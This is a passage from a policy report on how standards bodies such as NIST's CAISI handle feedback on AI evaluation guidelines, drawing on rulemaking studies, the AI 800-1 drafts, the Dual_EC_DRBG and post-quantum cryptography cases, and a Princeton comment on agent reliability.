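Better evidence would come from comparing how a standards body treats similar proposals from different people. Suppose the body accepts 60 of the 100 changes that companies propose to a guideline and 12 of the 40 that independent evaluators propose. The acceptance rates are 60% and 30%, and the gap has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the companies may have made better proposals. Outside experts could rate all 140 without knowing who wrote them. If the body had accepted a larger share of the companies' proposals than of equally rated ones from independent evaluators,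 favouritism would be a more likely explanation.

This method would miss topics that nobody raised or the standards body ruled out before drafting began. Researchers could look for such gaps by testing the same models under the guideline and under a broader method designed by people with no stake in the results. If the guideline mostly left out tests that the consulted companies' models failed, and cost or technical difficulty did not explain the omissions, that would be strong evidence of capture.

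Outsiders cannot currently make the first comparison for JTC 21 or the NIST AI Consortium, because neither publishes a record of who proposed what. They could make the second once NIST publishes a final version of AI 800-2.

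## Does feedback change the text?

A standards body could invite every kind of evaluator, pay them to attend and publish full minutes without changing its guideline. The rival channels differ mainly in how evaluators deliver a finding, but what the standards body must do after receiving it may matter more. ASHRAE and the NIST playbook team both accepted proposals all year round. ASHRAE's committee must answer each one by a deadline, and its energy standard has kept changing. The playbook stopped changing, and NIST did not have to answer commenters individually.

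Two cases prove little, since ASHRAE also has a long-established committee. Researchers have studied the effect of comments on binding US rules much more thoroughly.

### What happens to comments on binding rules

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules, invite written comments and consider them. Since the 1970s, courts have expected agencies to give reasons for rejecting comments that dispute a rule's factual or legal basis. A court may overturn a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection.

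*Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) followed 125 rules from the early 1980s to 2009. The rules covered chemical testing, workplace safety and broadcasting, each under a different agency. For each issue that commenters raised, the study recorded whether the final rule changed as requested. Industry sent 89% of the comments on chemical testing and about two thirds of those on the other subjects. The agencies rejected most requests, except on workplace safety rules. The Environmental Protection Agency rejected most of what the chemical industry wanted, even though hardly anyone else had commented.

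Counting changes does not show how important they were. Wagner and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which Marissa Golden looked at about ten rules and found only one major change. They also cite a 2020 government survey in which 49 of 52 agency offices said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. Officials have an obvious reason to say that comments matter, but both results could be right if agencies often make modest changes and rarely rethink a rule.

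In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro found a similar pattern. Agencies changed the text more than half the time when a comment asked only for clearer language, and much less often when it asked for a different policy. They gave their most detailed answers to comments on a rule's legal foundation but rarely changed the policy in response. An agency may write a long reply mainly to protect itself in court.

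Software can now compare far more rules. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, extracted every sentence that told someone what they must, must not or may do from 954 pairs of proposed and final rules. Only 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared and 2,050 were modified, while agencies added 6,700 new ones. These figures make drafts look more open to change than the older studies do, but Leahey's method counts a heavily reworded obligation as gone even if its meaning is the same. It also doesn't show whether a comment, a court case or a new administration caused the change.

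*Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, the largest of these studies of commenters' influence, covers the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker used a language model to read more than 65,000 letters on 417 proposed rules. They matched each answer to the question the SEC had asked, which gave them about 395,000 positions. Companies agreed with the SEC's draft 64% of the time, and small investors 39%. After the researchers controlled for the question, companies were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average letter writer to agree with the draft, but only 1.2 points more likely to agree with the provisions the SEC finally adopted. Small investors did best when the SEC dropped a provision altogether.

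Companies therefore seem to have gained most of their advantage before the comment period began. Those that met SEC officials were about seven percentage points more likely to agree with the draft. Downing and his colleagues stress that this agreement does not prove influence, because the SEC might have reached the same view alone. They also found that the SEC cited academics, lawyers and auditors far more often than those groups' success would suggest, so a citation in a final rule is weak evidence that the cited letter changed anything.

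Researchers disagree about how much business gains from commenting. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that only business commenters influenced the final text. *Comments that Count* reports that letters from listed companies about corporate governance were more likely to lead to material changes. The chemical companies that Wagner and colleagues studied mostly failed to change the text. The studies cover different agencies and define success differently, so an average across them would mean little.

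### What carries over to voluntary guidelines

The acceptance rates probably don't apply to NIST. No court will strike down AI 800-2 because CAISI ignored a comment, so CAISI has less reason to answer. But it is also freer to accept large changes. A court can overturn a binding rule that differs too much from the published proposal, so an agency that wants to make such a change may have to start another comment period, while NIST can restructure a guideline whenever it likes. Companies also usually have less to lose from voluntary advice than from binding rules.

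Two patterns are more likely to carry over because they don't depend on courts. Writers find it easier to correct a sentence than to abandon a structure they have spent a year on. People who speak to the writers before they draft also have an advantage over people who comment later. The AI companies that had worked with CAISI had that advantage when it wrote AI 800-2.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which made the broadcasting rules in Wagner and colleagues' study, partly avoided both problems. Only 11.4% of its first notices between 1990 and 2007 contained the text of a specific proposal. The rest invited people to define the problem and suggest solutions. After the comment deadline, participants could answer one another's claims. Each FCC rule drew about eight disputed issues, compared with 45 for each workplace rule. Wagner and colleagues suggest that commenters may have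 made fewer weak objections because they expected opponents to expose the weaknesses. NIST could add a reply round to a comment period without setting up a standing group.

Published replies also make influence easier to study. Ishii and Kameda examined 382 comments on Japan's Sixth Basic Environmental Plan, each paired with the government's reply. They linked 84 of the comments (22%) to identifiable changes in the text, a share that nobody outside NIST could calculate for AI 800-2.

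### The two drafts of NIST AI 800-1

Outsiders can at least compare two drafts of an earlier NIST guideline. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), or AI 800-1, advises developers on how to stop people from using powerful models to build weapons, attack computer systems or produce abusive images. The AI Safety Institute published the first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft.

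The guideline grew from two appendices in the first draft to five in the second, with new ones on measuring misuse risk, on chemistry and biology, and on cybersecurity. A new section set out what eight groups besides the original developers could do, including cloud providers, app stores and outside evaluators. The institute also put more emphasis on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do, although the first draft had already asked developers to compare a model with the other tools available to an attacker.

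Some commenters saw their feedback reflected in the changes. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes "aligned with our earlier feedback". These groups had an interest in appearing influential, so specific requests are a better test of whether feedback changed the text. SIIA, a software industry association, asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" where good technical guidance did not exist. Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report incidents and for advice on systems in which several AI agents interact.

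| Request | What the second draft contains | Link to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Label some practices "aspirational" (SIIA) | A new note that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully, given the state of the science | Fairly close, though it does not label individual practices |
| Add incident reporting (Center for Data Innovation) | A new passage on how the public can report misuse to incident databases and others | Partial, because the first draft already had an objective on collecting such information |
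| Cover systems of several agents (Center for Data Innovation) | No section or appendix on the subject | None visible |

Even a close match between a comment and a revision does not prove that the comment caused the change. Several people may have asked for the same thing, or the institute's staff may have already planned it. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) also cites an October 2024 memorandum in which the president told the institute to issue guidance on testing and managing such risks. That instruction came after the first draft and could explain part of the expansion.

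The institute's published list of changes also omits two deletions. The second draft's introduction no longer includes help with "deception and obfuscation" among its examples of misuse. It also no longer names bias, discrimination and hallucination as important risks outside the guideline's scope. The draft's contents page includes no response to comments. A civil rights group could object to the deletions in the second comment period, but it would have to find them by comparing the drafts itself.

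NIST appears to have made real use of the comments on AI 800-1, but it gave commenters no way to find out which ones it accepted or why it rejected the rest.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the post-quantum competition

NIST's cryptography standards have a longer record of feedback. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers, which computers need for secret keys. While the standard was still a draft, the cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen had reported that the output of one method, Dual_EC_DRBG, was not quite random, but NIST kept the method in.

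A worse problem became public in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave a short talk at a cryptography conference. The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the *x*-coordinate of *sQ*, then uses the *x*-coordinate of *sP* as its next secret. On such a curve, multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is impractical. Suppose, however, that whoever chose the points knew a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. They could reconstruct *sQ* from the output by trying about 65,000 values for the missing part, and then calculate

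*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

That would give them the next secret and let them predict all the generator's later output. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of doing this, and they could not show that anyone knew *d*. But NIST had not explained where the points came from.

NIST kept the generator in the new edition it published in January 2012. It did not advise people to stop using the generator until September 2013, after newspapers reported on leaked documents about the National Security Agency's efforts to weaken encryption. NIST dropped the generator from a draft in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015, almost eight years after the talk.

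NIST ran its post-quantum competition differently. In December 2016 it asked cryptographers to propose methods that could withstand attacks by quantum computers. A year later it accepted 69 submissions. It cut these to 26 in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020, and explained its choices in a report after each round. Anyone could attack the candidates and post the results on a public mailing list.

Rainbow, a digital signature method, was one of seven finalists in NIST's selection of post-quantum standards. In February 2022, Ward Beullens showed that he could recover a secret key for its smallest recommended version in about a weekend on a laptop. NIST left Rainbow out when it chose its first four methods that July, but kept SIKE, a key exchange method, for further study. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core,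 and its designers accepted that it was insecure. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024 without either method.

The difference was partly that NIST had to choose which candidates to keep at the end of every round of the competition, and cryptographers would have noticed if it had kept Rainbow without an explanation. Shumow and Ferguson also gave their warning in public, and the security expert Bruce Schneier brought it to a wide audience that November, but NIST had no fixed date by which it had to decide what to do about it.

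The two cases also differed in other ways. NIST could drop Rainbow with little disruption because nobody yet depended on a standard that included it, and other signature methods were available. It had already published Dual_EC_DRBG, which also had the backing of a powerful intelligence agency. Beullens could demonstrate his attack on a laptop, whereas Shumow and Ferguson had shown only that a secret number might exist. Cryptographers also gain prestige by breaking a famous candidate. The comparison therefore supports making regular, explained decisions but does not isolate their effect.

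AI evaluators would find the competition hard to copy in full, partly because it took nearly eight years to produce its first standards, and Rainbow survived for more than four of them. A flaw in an evaluation method is also rarely as clear as a stolen key. People may agree that a test gives inconsistent results and still disagree about whether the test is good enough.

### One finding in four channels

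On 31 March 2026, the last day of the comment period, Princeton University sent CAISI six researchers' work on AI agents in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. They found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability had improved only slightly.

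They divided reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as a reworded request, the ability to predict one's own failures, and the severity of those failures. Two agents can both have 70% accuracy but differ in consistency. One might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, while the other has a 70% chance of success on every task. If each task is run five times, the first agent succeeds every time on 70% of tasks, and the second on only about 17% (0.7⁵). A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second might fail on any task.

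The finding has exceptions. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. Errors in one benchmark's answer key had also made agents look overconfident, and nearly all their predictability scores rose when the researchers left out the faulty tasks. The models are now about a year old or more, so the size of the gap may have changed.

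The researchers made six requests. One modest request was to add a warning to Practice 3.3 that better accuracy does not imply better reliability. Another would restructure the guideline by making reliability a design principle for every test, with repeated runs and deliberate changes to the prompts. If NIST behaves like the agencies Shapiro studied, it is more likely to add the warning than to restructure the guideline. However, the researchers cannot see from the comment file how CAISI weighs either request. Other evaluators can read the letter only because Princeton put it online, and no public decision seems to have followed.

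A consortium task group could have debated the requests. A small testing company might have objected that five runs cost about five times as much as one, and the researchers might have agreed to repeat runs on only a sample of tasks. But the consortium was inactive in March 2026, and even an active group could agree on a compromise that never reached the AI 800-2 drafters.

In a joint test, several laboratories could check whether the gap appears with newer models and other benchmarks, and how many runs are enough. In the International Network's cybersecurity tests, more than five attempts at each task added little certainty, which fits the researchers' choice of five. Network members again discussed the difficulties of testing agents in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute. A joint test would give the best evidence, but somebody would still have to turn the result into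 advice.

With an open repository, the researchers could have proposed exact wording in February, and a maintainer could have accepted the warning within weeks while leaving the larger change undecided. But a busy volunteer could have left the proposal unanswered for a year, and NIST would have been free to ignore the result.

None of these channels guarantees that the finding will lead to a decision about AI 800-2. The joint test would improve the evidence, and the repository would make the discussion easiest to follow.

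### The parts of a working channel

A standards body could provide that guarantee by adding five things to whichever channel it already uses:

| Part | Problem it addresses | Effect on the Princeton comment |
|---|---|---|
| Intake at any time | Findings that arrive between comment periods | The researchers could send new results whenever they test newer models |
| A named owner | Warnings that nobody has to act on, as with Dual_EC_DRBG | One member of staff would have to obtain a decision on each request |
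| A deadline for reply | Long waits, such as ASHRAE's 13 months | With a limit of 60 days, the researchers would have had an answer by 30 May |
| A public log of decisions with reasons | Changes that outsiders cannot trace, as in AI 800-1 | Other evaluators could see six requests, six decisions and the evidence for each |
| A route to an interim update | Accepted changes that wait for the next edition | NIST could publish the warning about accuracy before it finished the rest of AI 800-2 |

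By the deadline, NIST should decide what happens next, though it need not reach a final verdict. It could accept the warning, reject a request as outside the guideline's scope, or postpone the rule on repeated runs until after a joint test. A postponed request would need a new date, or "under study" could become a way to ignore it. The named owner should also be able to put a proposal before whoever approves the text, so a junior employee who can only forward emails would not be enough.

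NIST already uses most of these practices, but separately. It takes submissions on its security catalogue year-round and updates the catalogue quickly. For its zero draft on testing, NIST said it would put submissions on the public record and might acknowledge significant contributions. It has not combined these practices with a dated reply to each request about AI evaluation.

Answering everyone would take a lot of work. If 70 people each made six requests, as the Princeton researchers did, NIST would have 420 to consider. At an hour each, that is more than ten weeks of full-time work for one person, not counting the time to test claims or revise the text. NIST could answer similar requests together and use short standard replies for spelling and layout. It could also ask for proposed wording, as ASHRAE does, but should not require it, because someone who finds a problem may not know how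 to fix it.

Staff might spend their time defending the draft. Federal agencies write long explanations partly because they expect lawsuits, and Shapiro's results suggest that the longest answers are not the most productive. A two-sentence reason would usually be enough for a voluntary guideline, provided the commenter could send new evidence and ask for reconsideration. Some findings would also need to be reported privately. An evaluator who discovers how a model can pass a biological weapons test undetected should not have to publish the method, but the log could record that NIST had received a sensitive report and when it decided what to do.

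### How to tell whether it works

The most useful measure is the time from a finding to a decision. NIST chose other methods over Rainbow less than five months after Beullens's attack. It advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG just over six years after the Microsoft talk. By 5 December 2026, the Princeton comment had apparently gone 249 days without a public decision.

A standards body must include unanswered requests when it calculates response times, or it can improve its median by ignoring the difficult ones. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 requests, half of them within 20 days, and never replies to the other 40. The median for answered requests is 20 days. The median for all 100 is the time it took to answer about the fiftieth, which could be several months. The standards body should also report the time from decision to publication separately, since evaluators can't use an accepted change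 until it is published.

The acceptance rate is harder to interpret. A high rate may mean that the body listens well or that people mostly send spelling corrections. The rate would be easier to interpret if requests for clarification were reported separately from requests for new advice, and both were broken down by type of commenter. If small evaluation groups had almost nothing accepted except typo corrections, you couldn't tell from the combined rate.

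Changing the text is useful only if it changes how people test. If NIST adopted the Princeton researchers' advice, it could check whether more evaluators reported repeated runs, as it could with token limits. It could also ask those who still ran each task once why they did so, and record their answers in the log as new feedback.
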